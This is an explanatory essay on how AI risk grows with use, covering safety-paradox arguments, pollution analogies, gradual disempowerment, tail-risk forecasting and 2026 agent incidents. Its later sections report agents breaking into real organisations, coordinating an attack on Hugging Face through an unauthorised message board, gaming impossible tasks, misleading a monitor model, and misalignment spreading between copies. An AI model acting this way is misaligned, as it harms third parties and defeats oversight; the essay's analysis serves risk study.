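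The two papers disagree mainly about whether people can still buy safety once they are rich enough to want it. Growiec and Prettner expect companies to hand decisions to AI because slower, human-run competitors would lose, and they expect the change to be irreversible. After that, the Kuznets curve can bend downwards only if lower risk serves the goals of the AI systems in charge. Growiec and Prettner therefore think society should pay heavily for safety research before the takeover, even if the chance of extinction is low. If society can't remove the risk, a social planner may prefer not to build such AI at all. They find an exception when welfare can grow without limit, because the possible gains can then outweigh extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk.

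### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further and argue that safety measures may make things worse. They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up, where a fall would break her ankle, and she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, which would then kill her, so anyone who cares about her should refuse to give it to her.

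Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure is certain, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. The third is that safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they let development continue for longer. The last is that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. Together these imply that people shouldn't make AI safer.

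The argument applies best to safeguards that let a company release a model it would otherwise have held back. It doesn't apply to every precaution. For example, sterilising scalpels doesn't lead surgeons to use increasingly dangerous ones.

An obvious answer is that safety can improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this.

The first is *bottlenecking*. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and the rest of the system can't make up for their errors. Suppose an alarm detects 99 percent of failures and the person who must respond succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. About 1.1 percent of failures then go unaddressed. If engineers make the alarm 10,000 times less likely to miss a failure, about 0.1 percent still go unaddressed because the person is no more reliable than before.

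They call the second problem the *perfection barrier*. Each further reduction in failures may be harder than the last, just as a dartboard target gets harder to hit as it shrinks, but causing damage doesn't require such precision.

Developers could use powerful AI to make AI safer, but the third problem, *equilibrium fluctuation*, would remain. Even if the power to protect and the power to harm grow together, the power to harm may be greater for short periods by chance. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually have the advantage, but a single lapse is enough for disaster, and later lapses do more damage because Luthor is stronger by then.

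These are good reasons to think that safety will never be perfect, but they don't show that a failure is certain within any particular period. Aviation has kept fatal accidents very rare even though pilots, mechanics and regulators make mistakes.

### When failure is only probable

Cappelen and colleagues offer a version of their argument for people who are unsure how bad a failure would be or how much safety measures would delay it. But this version still assumes that a failure will happen, and the argument changes considerably without that assumption.

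Suppose AI passes through ten stages of increasing power, after which the danger ends. A failure at the first stage does one unit of harm, and the harm doubles with each stage. The table compares a world that abandons AI after its first failure with one that carries on.

| Chance of failure at each stage | Chance of at least one failure | Expected harm if the first failure ends development | Expected harm if development continues |
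|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5.0 | 512 |
| 10% | 65% | 44.5 | 102 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the third column, the argument partly holds, because modest safety measures can do harm even if failure isn't certain. Cutting the failure rate from 50 to 10 percent makes the expected harm nine times larger, because AI that would have failed early, while it was weak, now often fails later, when it is strong. Safety becomes worthwhile only when the failure rate falls to about 0.5 percent, a hundredfold improvement.

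In the last column, every improvement helps because an early failure no longer protects anyone from a later one. The climber's case works because a broken ankle ends the climb, but aviation continued after its crashes. Many developers in several countries build AI, so one company's disaster might not stop the others. Nobody knows what the world would do after an AI failure that killed 10,000 people. It might well impose strict controls, which would put the answer somewhere between the two columns.

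The argument is also weaker if harm has a maximum. Once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, a later failure can't kill more people, so reducing the chance of failure is simply good. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI might do something worse than extinction, such as enslaving and torturing people forever.

They discuss two further answers. One is to accept that failures will happen and limit the damage, like hanging a net under the climber. This is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. The other is to argue that the first failure is the wrong thing to look at, because a long period of safe use brings large benefits, or because lessons from a failure can prevent later ones.

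### Whether the danger has an end

The pessimistic view is weakest if most AI danger is step hazard. Suppose the transition to superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and little danger follows it. A safeguard that halves the risk then raises the chance of long-run survival from 90 to 95 percent, even if nobody ever uses it again. This benefit lasts because the danger comes only once, whereas in Thorstad's example a century of perfect safety added only one century to the expected future.

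A safe superintelligence could also lower other hazards, for example by detecting new diseases, speeding up vaccines or protecting computer networks. Clancy describes a case where faster biological research gives terrorists new weapons before AI provides the defences, and many people die who would have lived if the research had come later. The AI system also has to stay safe and prevent other developers from building unsafe ones. Growiec and Prettner add that developers must solve alignment before AI takes control, since they would get no second attempt.

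Delaying AI has risks of its own, because other dangers continue in the meantime. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, another forum post, gives the example of opposition to nuclear power. Where opponents succeeded, coal use rose because demand for electricity continued. Similarly, a pause in AI development could leave society exposed for longer to pandemics or nuclear war that better technology might have prevented.

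Still, a faster route to safety can mean higher cumulative risk for a long time. *Book Review*, a forum post on the growth argument, gives a hypothetical example in which the risk of nuclear war is 0.2 percent a year, and faster growth raises it to 0.8 percent for a short period before it falls to 0.05 percent. If the dangerous period lasts 25 years, the cumulative hazard is higher on the faster path for the first 125 years than on a slower path where the risk stays at 0.2 percent. After 500 years, the chance of war is 35 percent on the faster path and 63 percent on the slower one. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could reasonably prefer the slower path.

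We can decide to reduce the danger without knowing whether it will end. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a successful transition leads to lasting safety, and a 60 percent chance that some hazard continues forever. If the transition carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of long-run survival is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 percent. Halving the transition risk raises it to 38 percent, and if the hazard continues, more people at least survive the transition.

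## How AI hazards differ from emissions

Whether a danger fades, persists or builds up depends partly on the kind of harm. For decades, environmental regulators have dealt with cars and factories becoming much cleaner while people drove and produced more. Air pollution is a useful comparison for some AI harms but misleading for others.

### Flows, stocks and single events

Urban smog is a *flow* problem. Wind and rain clear most of it within days, so today's smog depends on recent emissions. Carbon dioxide is a *stock* problem, because much of it stays in the air for centuries and the damage depends on how much has built up.

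Suppose a town emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. If 90 percent of the pollutant in the air clears each year, the amount settles at about 111 tonnes, and halving emissions cuts it to 61 tonnes within a year. If only 1 percent clears each year, the air holds 2,603 tonnes after 30 years. If the town then halves its emissions, the amount still rises to 2,627 tonnes over the next year, because the town adds more than the air loses.

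A *single irreversible event*, such as a dam collapse that destroys a town, does all its damage at once and follows neither pattern. A dam with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year does no damage until it collapses.

US figures show that cleaner technology can lower one kind of pollution while another keeps rising. According to *Air Quality*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency, total emissions of the six main air pollutants fell by 78 percent between 1970 and 2025. Over the same period, the miles Americans drove nearly tripled and the economy grew to about four and a half times its 1970 size. Emissions per unit of economic output therefore fell by about 95 percent.

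EPA's *Air Trends* reports that carbon dioxide emissions rose by 19 percent between 1980 and 2009. The six pollutants fell by 67 percent over roughly the same years. According to EPA, new vehicles in 2023 emitted less than half as much carbon dioxide per mile as 1975 models, and 31 percent less than 2004 models. But if every car on the road had halved its emissions per mile while driving nearly tripled, total emissions from driving would still have grown by almost half.

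The difference came largely from how much engineers could remove from the fuel. Refiners could take the lead out of petrol, and lead in the air fell by 98 percent between 1980 and 2005. They couldn't take out the carbon, so carmakers mostly had to make engines burn less fuel.

Even a falling total can be too high. In 2025, about 115 million Americans lived in counties where pollution exceeded at least one national air quality standard. Lower annual carbon dioxide emissions wouldn't have been enough either, because they would still add to the amount already in the atmosphere.

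### Limits on a rate and limits on a total

An *intensity standard* limits emissions per unit of output, while a *cap* limits total emissions. In 2007, California ordered an intensity standard for fuel that would limit producers' average carbon emissions per unit of energy sold. *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* (Holland, Hughes and Knittel, 2009) shows that such a rule can increase total emissions.

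Suppose a company sells 100 units of petrol, which emit 100 kilograms of carbon each, and 50 units of ethanol, which emit 50 kilograms each. Its emissions total 12,500 kilograms, an average of about 83 per unit. The government then limits the average to 75. The company can comply by halving its petrol sales, which cuts its total emissions to 7,500 kilograms, or by doubling its ethanol sales, which raises its total emissions to 15,000 kilograms.

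Companies that want to maximise profit do some of both. In a competitive market, the price of each fuel settles at

p = MC + λ(β − σ).

MC is the cost of producing one more unit, β is the fuel's emissions per unit, σ is the standard, and λ is the value to the company of being allowed one more kilogram of emissions. Each unit of petrol emits 25 kilograms more than the standard, and each unit of ethanol emits 25 kilograms less. If λ is $0.40, the standard therefore works like a $10 tax on each unit of petrol and a $10 subsidy for each unit of ethanol. A carbon tax at the same rate would add $40 to each unit of petrol and $20 to each unit of ethanol. The standard thus encourages people to use more ethanol even though ethanol also emits carbon.

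Total emissions rise if ethanol sales respond strongly enough to the subsidy. They can also rise under a lax standard, which makes the subsidy larger than the tax. But when Holland and colleagues simulated the US fuel market, they found that an increase was unlikely. In one version of the simulation, a 10 percent cut in emissions per unit of energy lowered total emissions by 45 percent.

Cost was the bigger problem in the simulation. The 10 percent cut cost between $307 and $2,272 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. A rule that divided each company's emissions by its past output would have achieved the same reductions for $60 to $868 per tonne. A company can't change its past output, so this rule works as a cap. Selling less fuel helps the company comply, whereas carpooling and driving less don't help under the ordinary standard.

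The same problem can arise whenever a rule limits a rate but is meant to control a total. Holland and colleagues cite a US education law that required a certain share of students to pass standardised tests. Schools could raise their pass rate by getting weaker students not to take them. In South Africa, pass rates on school-leaving exams rose after 1997 while the number of students who passed fell slightly.

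A developer could meet a limit on AI incidents per use by adding lower-risk uses, even though its total incidents would rise. Suppose its agents cause 10 serious incidents per million runs, and its chatbot causes one per million conversations. With a million runs and four million conversations a month, the developer has 14 incidents, or 2.8 per million uses. If a regulator allowed only 2 per million, the developer could comply by halving its agent runs, which would reduce incidents to 9 a month. It could also comply by giving away four million more conversations, which would raise them to 18.

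An AI company could easily lower its average number of incidents per use by adding free conversations, which cost much less to supply than ethanol. Separate limits for agents and chatbots would prevent this, but incidents would still increase as each kind of use grew. A regulator could also divide this year's incidents by last year's uses. Because last year's uses are fixed, this would cap the number of incidents, and the regulator would face the problems of dividing up a risk ceiling.

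Extra use of a safer product can still lower total harm if enough of it replaces use of a more harmful one. If the four million extra conversations replaced ones with a competitor's chatbot that caused five incidents per million, there would be 16 fewer incidents overall. A cap on the safer company alone could prevent that improvement.

### Which AI harms follow which pattern

Harm from bad advice to individual users is mostly a flow. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a medical chatbot that gives incorrect advice 1 percent of the time. With an average liability claim of $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. If developers cut the error rate to 0.01 percent, the expected cost falls to $50, and total harm also falls unless consultations grow at least a hundredfold. If the company withdraws the chatbot, it harms no new patients, although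 those already harmed may not recover.

Dependence on AI is more like a stock. Suppose hospitals let AI read their scans and stop training radiologists. The AI may read every scan correctly, but as radiologists retire, fewer people can do the work without it. If the hospitals then switched off the AI, training new radiologists would take years. Making the AI more accurate doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because hospitals would have more reason to rely on it. Institutions can erode in a similar way. If people stop trusting news reports because so many are fake, removing the fakes won't immediately restore their trust.

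Loss of control over AI is a single irreversible event. Almost every agent run would contribute no harm, so the average past harm per run would be zero until the event happened.

One product can cause harm in all three ways. A company's coding agents might introduce a few bugs each week, gradually leave the company without programmers who understand its software, and carry a small chance of escaping human control. Fixing the bugs would lower the incident rate without necessarily changing the other two dangers.

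### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators can estimate carbon emissions from the amount of fuel people burn, but no instrument measures the probability of an AI catastrophe. Even if one existed, companies couldn't offset a high-risk month with a low-risk one, as they can with emissions.

A power company that emits 100 tonnes too much in January can emit 100 tonnes less in February, and the climate ends up about the same. An AI developer allowed a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month might similarly run a 2 percent risk in January and promise to run none in February. Judged in advance, this is about as dangerous as running a 1 percent risk in both months. But once January is over, caution in February can't make up for the extra risk, because it can't undo a catastrophe that has happened, and if none has happened there is no damage to repair.

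A developer that gets through January safely can ask for a new allowance and truthfully say that last month's risk no longer endangers anyone. If the regulator agrees each time, the developer runs a 2 percent risk every month. After five years, the chance of catastrophe is about 70 percent, compared with 45 percent if the developer had stayed at 1 percent a month. Averaging over time works only if the regulator holds the developer to its promise after the danger has passed.

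Nobody can recall open weights, so each open release adds to a stock of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each model enables a new kind of attack with a 0.1 percent annual chance of causing a catastrophe. The table compares the cumulative chance of catastrophe if the developer withdraws each model after a year with the chance if every model stays available.

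| Years | Each model withdrawn after a year | All models stay available, but defences remove a fifth of the remaining danger each year | All models stay available, with no new defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 7.7% | 19% |

A permanently released AI model remains available, but better defences can make it less dangerous, much as natural processes reduce the harm from a pollutant by removing it. Software companies can fix the flaws that the model exploits, and governments can stockpile vaccines against the pathogens it helps people make. If defences improve quickly, the danger is more like smog, which soon clears. If they barely improve, it is more like carbon dioxide, which can stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

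Safety knowledge is also a stock, as in Gan's model. People learn almost nothing from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide that would make the next tonne harmless, but a month of testing a risky AI model can help developers make later models safer, including competitors' models if the findings are published. Unless it gave credit for this learning, a cap modelled on emissions limits would treat two equally risky months the same, even if one did much more to make future models safer.

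### The case that slow harms are neglected

Kasirzadeh argues that research on existential risk from AI has concentrated on sudden events and neglected harms that build up. In her *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligent system abruptly causes extinction or permanent decline. In her *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

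In her account, many separate AI systems first cause local problems, such as convincing fake videos or break-ins to household devices. These problems spread through particular connections, for instance from the media into elections or from trading software into the wider economy. There they interact with problems caused by other AI systems, and each makes the others worse. Institutions become less able to correct themselves, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability. Eventually, a shock causes several of society's systems to fail at once, though a healthier society would have absorbed it.

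Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust their governments or each other can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

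The cyberattack would be a disaster in any society, but here earlier damage makes it an existential catastrophe. Suppose a society can absorb all but the largest shocks, which come once a century on average, and that shocks at least half as large come four times as often. If the society loses half its capacity to absorb shocks, its hazard rate rises from about 1 percent a year to 4 percent, although the shocks haven't changed. If small disruptions wear away 3 percent of that capacity each year and repairs restore 1 percent, losing half of it takes about 34 years. A developer that counted only catastrophes per use would record no harm in that time.

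*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more radical argument, because it doesn't require any AI system to malfunction. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because businesses and governments need people's work. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to workers, whose wages help pay for the consumer spending that makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers to fund them and soldiers, who can refuse orders, to defend them.

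If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, people lose their wages and much of their bargaining power. Businesses that insist on human decisions lose customers to those that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. In the milder outcome, people remain wealthy but have little say in what happens. In the worst, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

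Protecting people's position in one area may weaken it in another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because protecting people's economic position would depend entirely on politics.

People could lose control of their economies and governments even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. A bank's lending model, a tax office's fraud detector and a political party's speechwriting tool could each pass all of its safety tests. With a failure rate p of zero, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives a total risk of zero for any number of systems N, so it misses this loss of control. This is the most fundamental objection to managing risk one deployment at a time, because even perfect safeguards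 on each model wouldn't address it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a danger from many AI systems without a single defining event. It concludes that protection would have to come mostly from outside the models, and that much of the work would be managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs.

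### Whether societies would adapt

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, such as people noticing what is happening and fighting back. People's beliefs about a technology can also change events by themselves. A rumour that a bank is about to fail, for example, can cause the withdrawals that make it fail. Workers and voters who expect AI to take their jobs might similarly force a change of course before it does.

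The criticism is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although in her account the government responds with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But governments eventually restricted smoking, so this example also gives Jedlička some support.

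The history of smog suggests that adaptation works when people can see the pollution, it harms the places that produce it, and the air clears soon after emissions fall. Carbon dioxide causes damage slowly and worldwide, so each country gains by leaving others to make the cuts. Dependence on AI looks more like carbon dioxide in this respect, because a company gets the savings from automation immediately while everyone shares the loss of human influence later.

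AI harms may also be harder to correct than smog, because people living with smog could still vote for cleaner air. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the harm from AI would itself reduce people's power to respond to it, so they would have to act while governments and businesses still needed them. Jedlička gives good reasons to think many people would try, but he doesn't show they would succeed in time.

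He also does not conclude that resistance would make the transition safe. He uses *social singularity* to mean a sudden social upheaval that expectations of very advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives. Resistance might therefore prevent a slow loss of influence but cause a political crisis.

Another objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that it is very hard to test. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much disruption a society can absorb before it collapses, or how long that would take. A society that hasn't collapsed might be resilient, or it might not have reached its limit yet. She replies that the complexity is a reason to monitor more carefully, and proposes separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do to detect threats to the whole banking system. She also calls for computer simulations, but acknowledges that methods for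 calculating how small risks combine don't yet exist.

Critics can add that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence for a permanent collapse, because most economies recovered.

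Gradual disempowerment is somewhat easier to test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of economic output that goes to workers, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the share of popular culture that people create. Workers' share of output has stayed close to 60 percent in the United States for over a century. A long decline in that share as AI spread would support their argument, and a decade of heavy AI use without such a decline would count against it.

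Even a clear decline wouldn't show that people were losing political power, and that link is the least tested step in the argument. Oil states provide some evidence for it, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, so it isn't a clean test, but it suggests that a government with strong institutions can grow rich from another source and still answer to its voters.

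## Whether rare failures stay independent as use grows

Most of the catastrophes that worry safety researchers begin with an AI model failing, though people could also lose influence gradually without any such failure. How quickly the risk from failures grows with use depends partly on whether each use fails independently of the others.

The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent, as rolls of dice are, so knowing that one use went wrong doesn't help predict whether the next will. That assumption may not hold for a million copies of the same model.

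### Recurring chances and fixed faults

Suppose one developer knows that its model fails at random in one use in a million. A second developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its model has a fault that makes it fail once in 10,000 uses, and a 99 percent chance that the model never fails. Both models have the same average risk per use, one in a million, and the same expected number of failures, but the chance of at least one failure soon differs as use grows.

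| Uses | Known rate of one in a million | 1% chance of a rate of one in 10,000, otherwise zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

The second developer's risk never rises above 1 percent because more use can't create the fault. If the fault exists, though, a million uses will produce about 100 failures.

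The second developer also learns more from a clean record. After 100,000 uses without a failure, the chance that its model has the fault drops from 1 percent to less than one in a million. The same record leaves the first developer's risk per use unchanged.

Treating a one-time risk as a recurring one can make AI look much more dangerous than it is. If a model has a 5 percent chance of a fatal flaw, counting that as a new 5 percent risk every month gives a 95 percent chance of disaster within five years. But if the model either has the flaw at release or never has it, the chance never exceeds 5 percent. Engineers who run large computer systems are used to risk being concentrated at the start, because new hardware and software often fail soon after being switched on.

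But each new model brings a new chance of a fault, so this danger, like step hazard, grows with the number of releases. If a developer releases 20 models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a serious fault, the chance that at least one model has such a fault is 18 percent.

A fault can also stay hidden until circumstances change. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which would appear in many situations and probably in testing, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only under narrow conditions. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the second kind might be just as dangerous, since the condition could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. A million safe uses before that condition arises would then provide almost no evidence of how the model behaves afterwards.

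### Forecasting the worst responses

Developers rarely know which case they are in, so they need a way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. Jones and colleagues use a method from *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics used to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

Of the failure probabilities they estimate for the test queries, they use only the ten highest. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n reaches. Among the worst queries, they expect

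−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from those ten queries. They then use the same curve for a much larger n.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds halved from eight to four when the number of queries rose tenfold. The method predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase, so the worst query in 10,000 should produce a dangerous answer 1 time in 100, and the worst in 100,000 should do so 1 time in 10. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers.

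Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000.

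A factor of ten is already a wide margin, and the typical error across all settings was about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on the whole sample. This improvement matters because a forecast that is too low could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere when a company gave it unusual instructions. The method again predicted rare choices much better than the simpler one did. But the test used artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these might not reflect what an agent would do in real work.

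The forecasts covered deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend that far, but a small error in the curve grows the further the curve is extended. In the example above, if the worst query in 1,000 had a one in 100,000 chance instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from one in ten to about one in 90.

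Real users can also behave differently from test users. An attacker who finds a query that works one time in ten can post it online. If 1,000 people copy it, they should get about 100 dangerous answers, but counting the query only once in a forecast would add just 0.1 to the expected total. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt this way. They suggest continuing to update the forecast after release, which would help if users' behavior changed gradually.

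*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds on the method and reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but its test was easier. It used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 queries to make forecasts for the other 70 percent, a group only a little over twice as large. The set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both groups.

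*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates for single rare events, which could improve the inputs to these forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that their results on a few tasks better predict their worst result on many. But according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose precision when a behaviour becomes rare enough.

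Jones and colleagues' method also treats each query as a separate draw, so it can't predict failures that one agent causes in another. In the summer of 2026, two organisations found such failures in their own tests, and a third found failures that shared a cause.

### The agent incidents of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In three incidents, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation while trying to complete a hacking exercise. These incidents involved six runs, so the rate was about two incidents, or four runs, per 100,000 runs.

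At two per 100,000, a company that ran a million agents a day would have about 20 break-ins daily. That figure is unreliable because it is based on only three incidents. Even if they were independent, they would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000.

The incidents weren't independent. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, which had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and said the same outside partner had built all four exercises. Each time, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem with the supply of tests "rather than four independent model failures". If one mistake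 explains the original three incidents, they are closer to a single event, and the plausible range for the rate widens to between about 0.02 and 4 per 100,000.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than one in 100 million, but most of those transcripts came from situations where nothing similar could have happened.

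The rate was much higher in a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic built with no permitted solution and ran 150 times. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind one of the real incidents, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. So the real incidents may have been rare mainly because models were rarely in that situation.

Suppose a model encounters a particular situation once in 20,000 runs and does harm in 80 percent of those runs. Its average rate is four harmful runs per 100,000. If a configuration error then puts 1,000 runs into that situation on one day, the expected number of harmful runs is 800, compared with 0.04 at the average rate.

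Unlike Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. If the actions had been spread randomly across runs, they would have affected about 18. The actions were also concentrated in one model.

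| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI says the 19 actions weren't separate incidents, and that most came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent left messages and accounts online, which later agents found and used. An earlier run could therefore change what happened in a later one, so the 122 runs were not independent trials.

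The Hugging Face attack shows this on a much larger scale. METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Those 700 were about 58 percent of the agents on the board, but less than 4 percent of all the agents if OpenAI launched at least 20,000.

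Many of the first agents to look for a way around the rules had been given tasks that, unknown to OpenAI, were impossible to solve as intended. This gave them the same reason to cheat, and the board let them divide the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. Together, the agents reached goals that METR says none could have reached alone.

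The attack began on 11 July, three days after the board appeared. Someone who counted attacks on Hugging Face during the first two days would have found none and had no basis for predicting 700.

These figures are poor estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The agents were doing hacking exercises, often without the filters that protect released models, and some exercises had no permitted solution. In Anthropic's simulation, an automated tester also adapted to the model and tried to provoke harmful behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often these conditions arise in deployment, and AISI says much the same about its own results.

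The error could also go the other way. Ordinary use exposes agents to far more situations than any test does, and Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't shown that its models could misbehave this badly. The incidents provide much better evidence that failures cluster than they do about how often failures will happen.

### How failures come to share a cause

Clustered failures aren't always worse than independent ones. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of attacking someone this week. If the agents fail independently, about 10 will attack, and almost never more than 25. If they share a flaw that makes either all of them attack or none, there is a 99 percent chance of no attacks and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. The average is 10 in both cases.

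If the company's security staff can stop 50 agents at once, independent failures will hardly ever overwhelm them, while the shared flaw will do so 1 percent of the time. But if a single successful agent is enough to cause a catastrophe, independent failures make one almost certain, while the shared flaw still carries only a 1 percent risk.

The most basic shared cause is the model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so copies in similar situations tend to make similar mistakes. Anthropic tested this by returning one of its models to the point in an incident where it had to decide whether the internet was real. In 75 percent of the replays, the model wrongly decided the internet was a simulation, as it had the first time. Copies don't respond identically every time, so some still stop when others carry on.

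Related models can share faults too, which weakens safeguards that use one model to monitor another. Anthropic tested a monitor based on another Claude model on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5 had written that everything was a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

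Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 runs and a monitor misses one failure in ten. If the two are independent, one run in 100,000 causes unnoticed harm. If the reasoning that misleads the agent always misleads the monitor too, the monitor catches none of the failures and the rate stays at one in 10,000. Anthropic says the cyberattack filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so safeguards that work differently can still help.

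Communication creates links even between agents that start out behaving well. If any agent can influence any other, a tenfold increase from 1,000 agents to 10,000 raises the number of possible links a hundredfold, from about 500,000 to about 50 million. Companies can prevent many of these links by keeping agents apart, though OpenAI had tried to do that with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

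A problem might also spread after release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model could seem well behaved in testing, develop a harmful goal in a few unusual cases, and pass it on to other copies through shared work or public text. Its example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. Redwood Research thinks deliberate, concealed spread of this kind is still quite unlikely because current models aren't reliable or stealthy enough, but it expects those limits to weaken soon.

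A failure that spreads between AI agents follows the same arithmetic as an epidemic. If each affected agent passes the failure to 0.5 others on average, one case leads to an average of two in total, including the first. At 0.9, the total is ten. Above 1, the failure can keep spreading until someone stops it or few agents are left to affect. Greater use could push the number above 1 by giving each agent more contacts, so the risk per use would rise even though the model hadn't changed.

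### One repair for every copy

Airlines have to repair a faulty part one aircraft at a time, but an AI company can correct a fault almost simultaneously in every copy it runs. A shared fault may also be easier to notice. If a model that handles a million uses a day fails once in 10,000 uses, the first failure should come after about 15 minutes on average. Repairing the fault after one day would limit the damage to about 100 failures. If those failures came from 100 unrelated faults, the company would have to find and fix each one separately.

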